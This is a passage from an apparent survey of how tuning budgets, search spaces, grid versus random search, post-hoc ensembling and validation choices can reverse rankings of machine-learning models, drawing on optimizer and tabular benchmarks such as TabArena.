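The choice of estimator often matters less than which trials the search happened to draw. In *Show Your Work with Confidence*, Lourie, Cho and He (2023) took two samples of 25 trials from the data on the LSTM and the simple network. In the first sample, the LSTM overtook the simple network after 20 trials by the plug-in estimate and after 13 by the unbiased one. In the second, the simple network stayed ahead throughout by both estimates. A reader could not have told from either pair of curves that there were too few trials to establish which model was better.

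The bootstrap, a common way to measure such uncertainty, draws new samples from the recorded trials to see how much the result varies. It fails here because no resample can contain a score better than the best one recorded. When Tang and colleagues used it to build 95 per cent confidence intervals from 50 recorded trials, the intervals for a budget of 20 trials contained the true value only about 70 per cent of the time.

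Lourie and colleagues instead built their confidence bands from the ranking property of random search. A recorded score's exact rank among all the model's configurations is unknown, but it follows a known probability distribution that is the same for every model. The method uses this distribution to set upper and lower limits for the whole tuning curve. At a confidence level of 80 per cent, the limits contain the complete true curve 80 per cent of the time, as long as the scores vary continuously.

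Bounding the first k trials of a curve at 80 per cent confidence takes about 6.25 × k recorded trials, or 125 for a budget of 20. The formula for near-best configurations can reduce this number. With 48 recorded trials, the original bands had no useful upper limit after about 8 trials, while bands based on the formula extended beyond 48. The formula-based bands are reliable only if the formula fits the model.

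Lourie and colleagues also recommend plotting the median best score instead of the mean, since half of all searches do better than the median and half do worse. This choice can also change which model wins. In the first example, A's median jumps from 0.80 to 0.90 at 7 trials, while its mean doesn't overtake B's until 9.

### Adam and SGD at different budgets

*Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (Prabhu Teja S, Mai and colleagues, 2020) measured how the tuning budget affects comparisons of optimizers. It compared versions of Adam, the predecessor of AdamW, with versions of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which has no separate step size for each weight. The nine tasks included image recognition, text prediction and an artificial mathematical problem. The study covered older optimizers on small networks, so its results don't show how Adam or SGD compares with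 newer optimizers such as Muon.

For each optimizer and task, the researchers trained networks with many random configurations and stored the results. To simulate a search with a budget of n, they drew n stored results and kept the best. Repeating this many times gave the expected result for each budget, with much less noise than a single search.

The most reliable choice was to tune only Adam's learning rate and leave its other hyperparameters at their recommended values. The SGD versions did about 20 per cent worse than this on average at small tuning budgets, but the gap narrowed to about 10 per cent as budgets grew. Much of SGD's apparent disadvantage at small budgets therefore arose because it was further than Adam from its best tuned performance. Performance had levelled off by the largest budgets, which suggests that more trials would not have closed the remaining gap.

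The stored results also show where the difference came from. On three of the tasks, Adam and SGD had similar best results, but Adam came close to its best over a wider range of learning rates. On the image data set CIFAR-10, the good ranges were about equally wide and SGD's best result was slightly higher. With small budgets the two did about equally well there, and with large ones SGD did better.

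Adding hyperparameters had a similar effect. A version of Adam with all four hyperparameters tuned can use any configuration available to the version with only the learning rate tuned. It still did worse on average on every classification task at budgets of up to 16 trials, because fewer of its random configurations were good. At large budgets it overtook the simpler version on three of these tasks, and its average gap over all nine tasks shrank to 2 or 3 per cent.

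Prabhu Teja S and colleagues found almost the same pattern when they repeated the analysis with a budget of computing time instead of number of trials. Counting only trials may be misleading when training runs are slow.

Their claim that the method is "entirely free of arbitrary human choices" goes too far. They treat the distribution from which the search draws each hyperparameter as part of the optimizer. To set these distributions, they searched wide ranges on the benchmark's own tasks, kept every configuration within 20 per cent of the best result, and fitted a distribution to each hyperparameter separately. The 20 per cent threshold and the separate fitting are human choices. When they instead linked the draws of SGD's learning rate and momentum, SGD did better at small budgets and worse at large ones. It stayed well behind Adam in both cases, so this choice did not change which optimizer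 won.

### Fifteen optimizers and four budgets

*Descending through a Crowded Valley* (Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig, 2021; first released in 2020) compared 15 optimizers on eight tasks. Each optimizer had budgets of 1, 25, 50 and 75 trials, where the single trial used the default settings. The researchers retrained each winning configuration with ten random seeds and reported the average test result. As with the previous study, the results about budgets are useful today but the ranking is not.

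With a constant learning rate, raising the number of trials from 25 to 75 changed which optimizer came first on four of the eight tasks. On the artificial mathematical problem, SGD rose from 11th place to first. On CIFAR-10, a version of RAdam fell from first place to eighth, and its accuracy dropped from 84.7 to 83.0 per cent despite the extra trials. More trials can't lower the best validation score, but the search can replace a good configuration with one that scored higher only by luck.

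Chance explains at least part of these changes. SGD's error on the mathematical problem fell by 2.1, while repeated runs of its final configuration had a standard deviation of 3.4. When Schmidt and colleagues tuned two of the optimizers again with new random seeds and the same budget, their rankings on individual tasks also changed. The budgets also differed in more than size, because the last 25 trials came from narrower ranges around the best earlier results. The simulated searches with Adam and SGD are therefore better evidence of how the budget itself affects a comparison, since they average over many searches and vary only the budget.

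Where an optimizer's inventors gave no guidance, Schmidt and colleagues used similar distributions for similar hyperparameters across all optimizers. As with copied learning rates, this can suit some optimizers better than others, and they acknowledge that the choice of distributions significantly affects the ranking. Random search cannot correct for a poor distribution, because it does not use past scores to choose the next settings.

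### Does grid search avoid the problem?

A grid search tries the same configurations every time, so it adds no search noise. It can still have a shortfall, which depends on the grid's spacing and range rather than on probabilities.

Suppose a grid tries learning rates of 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. A learning rate ten times too high or too low reduces one model's score by 0.01 and another's by 0.16, and the loss grows with the square of the distance from the best value on a logarithmic scale. If the best value for both models is exactly 0.001, neither loses anything. If it lies halfway between two grid points on that scale, each model loses a quarter as much as it would at a factor of ten, which is 0.0025 for the first and 0.04 for the second. Over many data sets whose best values fall at random positions between grid points, the average losses are about 0.0008 and 0.013.

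Grid search therefore has the same kind of bias as random search, in favour of models whose scores change slowly with their hyperparameters. This bias may be harder to notice in grid search, because repeating the search on the same data falls short by the same amount each time. Kégl could not have detected it in his experiment, because he treated the best result on the full grid as the best possible.

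A finer grid reduces the shortfall, but the number of extra trials needed depends on how many hyperparameters the model has. With d hyperparameters, a grid of n configurations has about n^(1/d) values of each, so its shortfall shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/d). The shortfall of random search shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/γ), where γ is the effective number of hyperparameters. If a model has seven hyperparameters but only two of them matter, 16 times as many trials will cut the shortfall to a sixteenth with random search, but only to a little less than half with grid search. Grid search therefore puts models with many unimportant hyperparameters at a further disadvantage.

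Neither method can find a good configuration outside the range it covers, so deliberately changing the range can affect the result of either one. Grids can also reflect the researcher's prior knowledge, which a reader doesn't see. An earlier study had found SGD as easy to tune as Adam, contrary to the results with simulated searches. Prabhu Teja S and colleagues attribute the disagreement to that study's grids, which were chosen by hand for each problem. Someone who already knows roughly where SGD's narrow range of good learning rates lies can place a few grid points inside it, which makes SGD look easy to tune.

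Unstable training can cause problems for both methods. Schmidt and colleagues trained a simple network with SGD and found that accuracy rose with the learning rate until it reached a zone where some runs succeeded and others failed completely. If each configuration gets only one run, either method may select a configuration from this zone because its run happened to succeed. A slightly lower learning rate would have given nearly the same accuracy without the risk of failure. This problem is more likely for a model whose best configurations lie next to such a zone than for one whose good region is stable on all sides.

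### Same rule, different shortfalls

Random search is neutral in two ways. It ignores scores when choosing configurations, and for the same number of trials it gives every model the same chance of finding one of its own top 5 per cent of configurations. Grid search is neutral only in the first way. The researcher fixes the grid before seeing any scores, but two models with equally large grids can have very different chances of reaching the top 5 per cent. Under both methods, the best score found can still fall further below the best achievable score for some models than for others.

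Another practical advantage of random search is that researchers can use its recorded trials to see how much the winner depends on the budget. A completed grid can provide similar information. Applying the unbiased formula to all the grid's scores gives exactly the expected best score of a random search that tries n different points of that grid. Plotting this score against n can show that a model was still improving when the budget ran out, but not what the grid missed between its points.

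## Can the choice of search space decide the result?

The choice of search space can decide the result, because no tuning method can find a good configuration outside its search space. Whoever sets the spaces can therefore decide which models get a chance to do well. *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It* (Cooper, Lu and colleagues, 2021) overturned a well-known result about optimizers by tuning one more hyperparameter over a wide enough range.

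### Why models cannot share a search space

Since a random forest and an SVM have different hyperparameters, "the same search space" has no clear meaning for them. A shared name doesn't help much either, as the best learning rates of AdamW and Muon showed. Sergazinov, Chistyakov and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Search Spaces for Tabular Machine Learning*, tuned several models that have a hyperparameter called the learning rate. Three of them had these ranges:

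| Model | What the learning rate sets | Range searched | Share of a common range from 0.00003 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP (a plain neural network) | Size of each training step | 0.00003 to 0.001 | 34% |
| RealMLP (a neural network with carefully chosen defaults) | Size of each training step | 0.02 to 0.3 | 26% |
| LightGBM (gradient boosting) | How much each new tree changes the prediction | 0.001 to 1 | 66% |

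RealMLP's lowest learning rate is 20 times the MLP's highest, although both are neural networks, probably because RealMLP scales its weights differently. If a benchmark drew every model's learning rate from the common range, evenly on a logarithmic scale, about two-thirds of the MLP's trials and three-quarters of RealMLP's would fall outside their ranges in the table, but only a third of LightGBM's would. Using identical ranges would therefore probably favour LightGBM.

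### When a general method loses to its own special case

Model B is a special case of model A if some setting of A makes it behave exactly like B. The best configuration of A must then be at least as good as the best configuration of B, so with enough tuning, A should never lose a comparison with B.

If B wins anyway, the shortfall formula gives a minimum for how unequal the tuning was. Let R be the best score that any configuration could reach. Since R(A) is at least R(B),

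T(A) − T(B) ≥ S(B) − S(A).

Suppose model A can imitate model B exactly, so A's best possible score is at least as high as B's. If B still wins by 0.02, tuning left A at least 0.02 further below its best score than it left B. The SVM comparison at Weka's default settings was close to this case. The RBF version lost to the linear version by about 12 points, although an RBF SVM can closely imitate a linear one.

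The argument holds only if the search space contains the settings that turn A into B and the search has enough trials to find them or others that work equally well. Comparisons of optimizers often fail the first condition because researchers hold constant the hyperparameter that would have made the general optimizer behave like the simpler one.

### Two search spaces and two conclusions about Adam

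*The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (2017) argued that adaptive optimizers such as Adam often reach very different solutions from SGD. It included an artificial classification problem on which SGD made no test errors while Adam got almost half the answers wrong. In one of its practical experiments, SGD trained VGG16, an image-recognition network, to higher accuracy on CIFAR-10 than Adam did. So did heavy ball, a version of SGD with momentum, where each step continues partly in the direction of earlier ones.

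Cooper and colleagues repeated the VGG16 experiment. They tuned the learning rate on a grid, left Adam's other hyperparameters at their defaults and trained each configuration five times. SGD and heavy ball again outperformed Adam. When they also tuned Adam's epsilon, which most users never change, and included very large values, all three optimizers reached about the same accuracy.

A significance test on the original results would not have revealed the problem, because it cannot take account of configurations that nobody tried.

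Making the grid coarser can be enough to change the winner. Cooper and colleagues also trained an LSTM to predict text with heavy ball and with Nesterov, another version of SGD with momentum. Nesterov won when the grid contained learning rates of 1, 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 40. Heavy ball won when the grid contained only 10, 20, 30 and 40. The larger grid included all four of those values, so unless chance played a part, Nesterov's best learning rate must have been one of the five that the smaller grid left out.

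### How epsilon can turn Adam into SGD

The special-case argument explains the VGG16 result. Leaving out a small correction for the first few steps, Adam updates each weight by

new weight = old weight − η × m / (√v + ε),

where η is the learning rate and ε is epsilon. The gradient is the slope of the error as that weight changes, m is a running average of recent gradients, and v is a running average of their squares.

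ε is usually 0.00000001 and serves only to prevent division by zero. Suppose √v is 0.01 for one weight and 0.0001 for another. Adam then multiplies m by about 100 for the first weight and about 10,000 for the second, so each weight gets its own step size. If ε is 1, the multipliers are 0.990 and 0.9999, so the two weights get almost the same step size and Adam behaves like SGD with momentum.

*The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods* describes SGD and adaptive optimizers with one general formula, in which SGD is the case with no rescaling for individual weights. But its experiments kept ε at the usual tiny value, so the search could never reach that case.

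Adding ε to the search space is not enough if the range is too narrow. When Cooper and colleagues tuned ε over small values only, they got the same result as the original study. Adam caught up only when ε was around 10¹¹.

The learning rate η has to rise with ε, because Adam's step size depends on the ratio η/ε when ε is large. With ε = 1 and a typical Adam learning rate of 0.001, the steps would be 500 times smaller than with a ratio of 0.5, and training would hardly progress. A researcher who raised ε but kept the usual learning rates would see accuracy fall and might conclude that large values of ε are bad.

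This is a problem of parameterisation, the choice of which quantities the search varies. Cooper and colleagues drew ε from between 10¹⁰ and 10¹², and drew the ratio η/ε, instead of η itself, from between 0.5 and 0.7. If only ratios in that range work well, every trial of their search would have a good ratio. A search that drew η and ε independently on logarithmic scales, with η's range just wide enough to allow the same combinations, would have a good ratio in only about 7 per cent of its trials. With 20 trials, it would miss the good ratios altogether about a quarter of the time.

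An optimizer with ε at 10¹¹ behaves almost exactly like heavy ball, so it is debatable whether it should still count as Adam. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that a narrower claim, about Adam with a small ε, might have passed their test. The original result may still be good advice for someone who always leaves ε at its default, but it doesn't show that SGD beats every version of Adam.

### When is a conclusion safe from deception?

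Cooper and colleagues call the problem hyperparameter deception, although it can be unintentional. They define it using an idea from René Descartes, a demon that tries to mislead the researcher. The demon can run the tuning as often as it likes, with any allowed search space and random seed, and discard any results it wants to hide. Its only limit is that this must take no more than time t on average.

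Let p be the claim "SGD beats Adam". A procedure for drawing conclusions is t-non-deceptive if

not (◇ₜ B p and ◇ₜ B not-p).

Here B p means that the researcher concludes p from the results, and ◇ₜ before a statement means that the demon has a strategy that is certain to make the statement true within its time limit. The procedure fails if the demon could make the researcher conclude p but could also have made them conclude not-p. The VGG16 comparison fails because one grid leads to p and the other to not-p.

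These symbols come from modal logic, which deals with what is possible or necessary. Cooper and colleagues chose it over statistics because researchers don't pick their search spaces at random from any known distribution, so there are no probabilities to calculate with.

A simple rule satisfies the definition. The researcher accepts p only if the results support it and no demon with time t could have produced results supporting not-p. Suppose a demon could get this researcher to accept either p or not-p. To get them to accept not-p, the demon must be able to produce results supporting it, but then the researcher could not accept p under the rule. The rule is hard to use because the researcher would have to know what every possible search could produce.

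### Defended random search

Cooper and colleagues therefore also propose a practical method, which they call defended random search:

1. The researcher chooses a group size K and a number of groups R, and runs a single random search of K × R trials.
2. The researcher divides the trials into R groups of K. This is legitimate because the trials of a random search are independent.
3. The researcher looks at each group separately and draws the usual conclusion from its best results.
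4. The researcher accepts a conclusion only if all R groups support it, and otherwise concludes nothing.

A demon can easily get one group that happens to support p by repeating the search, but now it needs R such groups in the same search. If half of all possible groups would support p, ten groups will all support it in only about one search in 1,024. If 99 per cent would, an honest researcher using ten groups will accept p about 90 per cent of the time.

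A theorem states how many groups are enough. It assumes that the allowed search distributions are not too different. For any set of configurations, the probability under one distribution may be at most e^γ times the probability under another. If t is measured in trials, the method is then t-non-deceptive whenever

R ≥ √( t × e^(γK) / K ).

If the demon has 100 times as much time, the researcher needs only ten times as many groups. But the number also depends heavily on γ and K. Suppose the demon can run 10,000 trials. If the probabilities can differ by at most 10 per cent and each group has 5 trials, the researcher needs 57 groups, or 285 trials. If they can differ by a factor of two and each group has 20 trials, the researcher needs about 23,000 groups, or 458,000 trials. The demon couldn't finish even one search of that size, so the guarantee is trivial.

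The assumption about the distributions fails if one allowed space includes large values of ε and another leaves them out, because no finite factor then relates their probabilities. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the change of search space that reversed the VGG16 result. It applies only to different ways of distributing trials within a range the researcher has already chosen.

The theorem only rules out contradictory conclusions, and Cooper and colleagues make clear that their method guarantees nothing about how good the algorithms really are. If every allowed distribution places almost no trials in the region where a model performs well, all the groups may agree on the wrong winner.

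### The defence applied to Adam

To test the method on VGG16, Cooper and colleagues first looked for a suitable range of ε. They trained the network once at each power of ten from 10⁻¹² to 10¹² and narrowed the range around the best results. Then they ran 200 random trials of each optimizer.

They used a looser rule than the theorem's. They drew 11 of the 200 results at random, took the majority conclusion, and repeated this 10,000 times. They accepted a conclusion if enough of the repetitions agreed with it.

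| Claim | Share of repetitions in favour | Accepted at 75%? | Accepted at 80%? | Accepted at 90%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD does not beat Adam | 78.8% | Yes | No | No |
| Heavy ball does not beat Adam | 83.2% | Yes | Yes | No |

The researcher never accepts the original claim that SGD and heavy ball are better, and at the strictest threshold accepts no claim. That seems reasonable, since the three optimizers have nearly equal accuracy.

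The search spaces in this experiment were not equally well prepared. According to the published logs, heavy ball's learning rate ranged from almost 0 to almost 1, and many of its trials reached only 10 per cent accuracy, which is no better than guessing. Adam had the narrow range of ratios, and all its trials reached at least 91 per cent. The best single trial was 92.44 per cent for heavy ball, 92.33 for SGD and 92.14 for Adam, so a comparison of best trials would have put Adam last. The vote favoured Adam because it appears to compare individual trials, as if each optimizer had a tuning budget of one trial. Even a defended search can therefore favour the model with the more carefully prepared search space.

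### An agent that enlarges the search space

In a recent study on tabular data, Sergazinov and colleagues asked an AI coding agent, Claude Code, to enlarge the search spaces of five models. These were the MLP, RealMLP, LightGBM, TabM (which averages the predictions of 32 neural networks that share most of their weights) and TabICLv2 (a pretrained network that predicts from a table of examples without further training).

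1. The researchers divided each model into parts, such as data preparation, architecture, training method and the way it makes its final predictions.
2. The agent wrote alternative versions of each part. It saw the model's code and a summary of the original paper, but none of the data sets that would be used for the comparison.
3. The researchers added the choice of version for each part to the model's search space, alongside the existing hyperparameters.
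4. On each data set, TPE searched the original space and the enlarged one. It had 200 trials for each space, or 100 on large data sets.

The agent had to write a search space only once per model, at a cost of about $10. For the MLP, it produced 61 alternatives for predicting numbers and 57 for predicting classes.

Across 45 data sets, the enlarged space improved the overall standing of four of the five models. The exception was RealMLP, whose developers had already refined its defaults on many other data sets. The average gains were modest, at 0.8 per cent for LightGBM and 0.5 per cent for both the neural networks and TabICLv2. They were larger on small data sets where the task was to predict a number, and the MLP gained 3.7 per cent on these.

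TabICLv2 ran with its published settings in the original condition but got 100 tuning trials in the enlarged one, so some of its gain may come from being tuned rather than from the larger search space. Equal numbers of trials also didn't always take equal computing time. With the enlarged space, a typical training run took 2.4 times as long for TabICLv2 but slightly less time for RealMLP.

A further experiment with the MLP suggests that the number of options in a search space affects how much tuning helps. Sergazinov and colleagues gave TPE random selections of the agent's alternatives and tuned the network on 18 data sets. The average gain over the original space was 0.4 per cent with 8 alternatives, 0.6 per cent with 32 and 1.2 per cent with all of them. The gains with partial selections were uncertain, but the average rose with each increase in the number of alternatives.

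### What happened to the ranking

Sergazinov and colleagues also tested the enlarged spaces on TabArena, a public benchmark that rates tabular models on the Elo scale used in chess. They tried 200 random configurations of each model in each space, and the ratings below are for combinations of the best ones.

| Model | Elo with the original space | Elo with the enlarged space | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
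| TabICLv2 | 1573 | 1612 | 39 |
| RealMLP | 1502 | 1557 | 55 |
| TabM | 1414 | 1497 | 83 |
| LightGBM | 1402 | 1409 | 7 |
| MLP | 1295 | 1421 | about 125 |

LightGBM leads the MLP by 107 points with the original search spaces but trails it by 12 with the enlarged ones. A 12-point lead means little, but LightGBM's clear advantage has disappeared even though the number of trials stayed the same. If the MLP alone had received a larger space, it would have passed TabM as well.

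Sergazinov and colleagues attribute the pattern to how much work had already gone into each model. The MLP had the least developed search space and gained the most. They say RealMLP and LightGBM gained the least, although by their figures TabICLv2 gained less than RealMLP. The MLP's original space followed the one TabM's developers had used to compare a plain network with their own model. A ranking based on spaces like these partly reflects how much effort went into each model's space.

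LightGBM's small gain may also be due to limits on what the agent could change. The agent could rewrite almost every part of the MLP, including its architecture and training method, but for LightGBM and TabICLv2 it could change only the data preparation and the final prediction step. The MLP therefore had more room to improve. If the agent changed both the MLP's architecture and its training method, the result is arguably a new variant rather than a tuned version of the old network.

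The results are less favourable when the search keeps only the best configuration. The MLP still gained 79 points, but RealMLP gained only 14 and TabM 3, and LightGBM lost 53. The enlarged space contains every configuration in the original one, so with enough tuning LightGBM should never do worse. But 200 random trials were not enough, just as 16 were not enough for Adam with all four hyperparameters tuned. In the MLP's enlarged space for predicting numbers, the original network is one of about 49 million combinations of parts.

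### Who should write the search space?

A model's developers are the obvious people to ask for a search space. They know which hyperparameters matter, which ones have to change together and where training starts to fail. In the main experiment, the agent hardly improved on the space from RealMLP's developers, which shows how valuable this knowledge can be. People who plan to use the developers' recommended space will also want to know how well the model does with it.

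But developers don't all put the same effort into defining search spaces, and an old baseline may have nobody maintaining it. The greatest risk is that the inventors of a new method also define the search spaces for the methods it is compared with. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* describes this as a conflict of interest.

A benchmark's organisers have less reason to favour any particular model and can spend the same effort on each, but they may still choose poor search spaces for models they don't know well. They could easily leave Adam's ε fixed, or give RealMLP the learning rates of an ordinary neural network, without meaning to put either at a disadvantage.

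Even experienced researchers can't completely prevent the choice of search space from affecting the result. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, a large team wrote search spaces for eight popular optimizers and ran tens of thousands of tuning trials. AdamW and a close relative scored higher than heavy ball and Nesterov, largely because it was hard to construct good search spaces for heavy ball and Nesterov. This may be a real disadvantage for users, who would face the same difficulty, but it doesn't show that these two optimizers train networks worse with good settings.

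The team also found that a good search space has to suit the tuning budget. Whoever defines the space therefore needs to know the budget first, and a space published for one budget may be a poor choice for another.

An agent could write every model's search space from the same instructions, but the quality of its spaces varies from one attempt to the next. Sergazinov and colleagues had two agents each write the MLP's space five more times. All ten new versions beat the original, whose score they fixed at 1000 Elo points, but the scores ranged from 1056 to 1182, and the same agent wrote both the worst and the best. An agent may also produce more good ideas for popular models than for obscure ones, as a language-model tuner might.

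For most benchmarks, it is probably best to let developers write the search spaces for their own models and organisers write those for baselines that nobody represents. The organisers can then check each space by widening its ranges until performance gets worse, as Cooper and colleagues recommend. They need to widen linked hyperparameters together, or a test of Adam's ε could stop long before reaching the values that matter.

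## Does it matter how the trials are used after the search?

A search produces a list of configurations with their validation scores. How the researcher uses this list can change which model wins, even if the engine, search space and budget stay the same. The result can depend on whether the researcher keeps only the best configuration or combines several, and on whether the scores come from a single held-out part of the data or from cross-validation. The number of configurations compared on the same validation data also matters, because with more of them, the top score is more likely to be due to luck.

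### Combining configurations

Post-hoc ensembling combines the predictions of several configurations that the search has already trained. The usual method is greedy ensemble selection, an algorithm from 2004. Purucker and Beel (2023), in *CMA-ES for Post Hoc Ensembling in AutoML*, name AutoGluon, Auto-Pytorch and MLJAR among the automated machine-learning systems that use it. Salinas and Erickson (2023), in *TabRepo*, describe a version that works like this:

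1. During the search, the program saves each configuration's predictions for the validation examples.
2. The algorithm starts the ensemble with the configuration that has the lowest validation error.
3. It tries adding each configuration in turn, including any already in the ensemble, and calculates the error of the averaged predictions.
4. It keeps the addition that gives the lowest error.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 for a set number of rounds. A configuration that it has picked twice counts double in the average.

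Suppose a search has tried three configurations, A, B and C. On three validation examples, A's predictions are off by +1, −1 and +1, B's by +1, −1 and +2, and C's by −2, +2 and +1. The table shows the ensemble's mean squared error after each possible addition.

| Addition | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| B | 2.00 | 1.42 | 0.59 |
| C | 3.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

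The algorithm picks A, then C, then A again, and ends with a combination that has a third of A's error. C is the worst configuration on its own, but two of its three errors are in the opposite direction to A's. B is better than C but is never picked, because it makes almost the same mistakes as A.

How much a model gains therefore depends on how differently its configurations err. If k configurations all have mean squared error σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ and average zero, the error of their plain average is

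σ² × [ ρ + (1 − ρ)/k ].

Averaging ten configurations removes 45 per cent of the error if ρ is 0.5, but only 9 per cent if ρ is 0.9. A study that combines configurations will therefore favour models with a low ρ more than a study that keeps only the best configuration.

### The same trials with a different winner

The best evidence that this changes rankings comes from *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark on which Sergazinov and colleagues tested their agent's search spaces. *TabArena* compared 16 models on 51 data sets, picked by hand from 1,053 candidates. It ran 14 of the models with the default configuration and 200 random ones, and the other two only with their defaults. Half of the 14 search spaces came from the models' developers, and most of the rest came from earlier work.

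Erickson and colleagues scored three versions of each tunable model: the default configuration, the one with the best validation score, and a greedy ensemble of the model's own configurations. They set the Elo rating of a default random forest to 1000. If one model's rating is d points above another's, its expected share of wins against that model is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

which is 64 per cent for a lead of 100 points and 91 per cent for a lead of 400. These are the ratings of six models:

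| Model | Default | Tuned | Tuned and ensembled | Gain from tuning | Gain from ensembling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP | 1246 | 1349 | 1569 | 103 | 220 |
| TabM | 1348 | 1455 | 1552 | 107 | 97 |
| LightGBM | 1206 | 1450 | 1532 | 244 | 82 |
| CatBoost | 1432 | 1475 | 1489 | 43 | 14 |
| XGBoost | 1229 | 1409 | 1446 | 180 | 37 |
| Random forest | 1000 | 1150 | 1201 | 150 | 51 |

CatBoost led when each model kept only its best configuration, but RealMLP, TabM and LightGBM all passed it with ensembling. RealMLP rose the most, since its best single configuration rated below CatBoost with default settings and its ensemble rated highest of all. The ratings imply that CatBoost would beat RealMLP 67 per cent of the time with single configurations and 39 per cent with ensembling. Both rankings use the same recorded trials, so the change of leader required no new training.

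The three reversals are not equally certain. LightGBM's lead over CatBoost is only 43 points, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals of their ratings overlap. Elo ratings also don't reflect the size of a win. Erickson and colleagues also report improvability, the percentage by which the best method's error on a data set is lower than the model's own, averaged over the data sets, so lower values are better.

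| Model | Tuned | Tuned and ensembled |
|---|---|---|
| RealMLP | 9.8% | 6.4% |
| TabM | 7.7% | 6.7% |
| LightGBM | 9.0% | 8.3% |
| CatBoost | 7.8% | 7.6% |

By this measure TabM is level with CatBoost before ensembling, and LightGBM is still behind it afterwards. Only RealMLP's reversal appears on both scales.

Erickson and colleagues argue that a benchmark misrepresents what models can achieve unless it includes ensembling. That is right for users who want the most accurate predictions however much computation they need, but an ensemble has to run every configuration it contains. With ensembling, RealMLP's typical prediction time for 1,000 examples rose from 0.5 to 10.3 seconds, and CatBoost's rose from 0.08 to 0.65 seconds. Users who need fast predictions may do better to follow the ranking of single configurations.

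TabArena cannot show whether another engine would have changed the ranking, because Erickson and colleagues fixed the 200 random configurations in advance to make the ensembles easy to study. They acknowledge that this rules out testing more advanced engines or measuring how much the results depend on which configurations were drawn.

The benchmark also has a public leaderboard, which TabArena's maintainers were still updating in August 2026 and had extended to new kinds of data. The competition has changed since 2025. Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning* reproduces the official ratings from June 2026. Among single models on the 36 smaller data sets, the top five were all foundation models, which are networks pretrained on many tables that most studies run without tuning. The best gradient-boosting model was about 250 rating points behind the leader, so it would beat the leader in roughly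 one contest in five.

### Do the same models gain on other data?

*Beyond IID* (Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2026) measured the gains from tuning and from ensembling separately on 142 data sets, including 49 of TabArena's 51. Many of the data sets not in TabArena test a model on later dates or on groups it has not seen, such as patients from another hospital. The study used TabArena's search spaces but only 25 random configurations per model, to save computing time.

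They rescaled the errors on each data set so that the best method got 0 and the worst got 1. To measure how consistent each gain was, they ranked the data sets by the size of the change, added up the ranks where the model improved, subtracted the ranks where it got worse, and divided by the sum of all the ranks. The result is 1 if a model improves on every data set and 0 if gains and losses balance.

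| Model | Default error | Tuned error | Ensembled error | Consistency of gain from tuning | Consistency of gain from ensembling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.343 | 0.195 | 0.176 | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| XGBoost | 0.346 | 0.236 | 0.224 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| RealMLP | 0.271 | 0.166 | 0.121 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Extremely randomised trees | 0.517 | 0.370 | 0.341 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Random forest | 0.497 | 0.393 | 0.379 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
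| Linear model | 0.713 | 0.614 | 0.571 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| CatBoost | 0.204 | 0.174 | 0.167 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| TabM | 0.237 | 0.189 | 0.173 | 0.46 | 0.79 |

Tuning and ensembling each helped all eight models, and every gain was statistically significant. LightGBM gained most consistently from tuning and RealMLP from ensembling. A study that stops after tuning therefore leaves out ensembling, the step that helps RealMLP, TabM and the linear model most reliably.

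Most of TabArena's reversals did not recur, however. RealMLP already led CatBoost by 13 Elo points after tuning, and ensembling widened the lead to 75. With ensembling, TabM passed CatBoost by only 4 points, and LightGBM stayed 20 behind. The different data sets or the smaller number of configurations could explain why fewer rankings reversed. Ensembling again helped some models much more than others, but whether that changes the winner depends on how close the models were beforehand.

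On some data, ensembling hardly helps. In *Do Tabular Foundation Models Know Physics?*, Tenachi, Hezaveh and colleagues (2026) generated tables from 316 equations, mostly from physics, and gave each conventional model 25 random configurations. Greedy ensembling measurably improved only RealMLP. For TabM, CatBoost, a Gaussian process and a linear model, the typical change was indistinguishable from zero. Raising the number of ensembling rounds from 25 to as many as 200 gave results identical to four decimal places.

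Tenachi and colleagues attribute this to the data. When an exact equation generates the target, different configurations of a model converge on the same function and make correlated errors, so averaging their predictions removes little of the error. But RealMLP's search space varies the network's architecture and training schedule widely enough to produce distinct solutions. The explanation fits their noiseless tables best, but they also used tables with 1 or 10 per cent noise.

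RealMLP gained the most from ensembling in all three studies. The physics study is useful confirmation because one of RealMLP's developers worked on the other two, TabArena and *Beyond IID*.

### One validation split or several

Suppose a data set has 1,000 training examples and a configuration's true accuracy is 80 per cent. If the researcher holds out 200 examples for validation, chance typically moves the measured accuracy by about 2.8 percentage points. Eight-fold cross-validation uses each of the 1,000 examples for validation once, which reduces the typical error to about 1.3 points but requires eight times as many training runs.

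Of the 13 earlier tabular benchmarks that Erickson and colleagues list, nine validated on a single split, which takes less compute than cross-validation. Their own benchmark, TabArena, used eight-fold cross-validation. When they tried a single split instead, all the models did much worse, and the ranking shifted in favour of models with built-in ensembling.

This shift probably has two causes. Validation scores from a single split are noisier, so the search chooses worse settings. TabArena also averages the test predictions of the eight copies of a model trained during cross-validation, whereas a single split leaves only one copy. Losing the other seven should matter less for a model such as TabM, which already averages 32 networks. The comparison does not separate the two effects.

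For very small data sets, even eight folds may be too few. Purucker and colleagues tested this with four models on data sets of up to 500 training examples. They replaced eight-fold cross-validation with five repeats of five-fold cross-validation, which trains each configuration 25 times. All four models improved, and tuned RealMLP improved most. The ranking hardly changed, so better validation here affected the gaps between models more than their order. As in TabArena, part of the improvement may come from averaging more copies of each model.

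### Overfitting through long searches

A search always keeps the configuration with the best validation score so far, but that configuration may do worse on new data than an earlier favourite. Schneider and colleagues call this overtuning and define it as

overtuning = test error of the current choice − lowest test error of any choice so far.

To compare searches, they divide it by the largest improvement the search had achieved:

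relative overtuning = overtuning / (test error of the first configuration − lowest test error of any choice so far).

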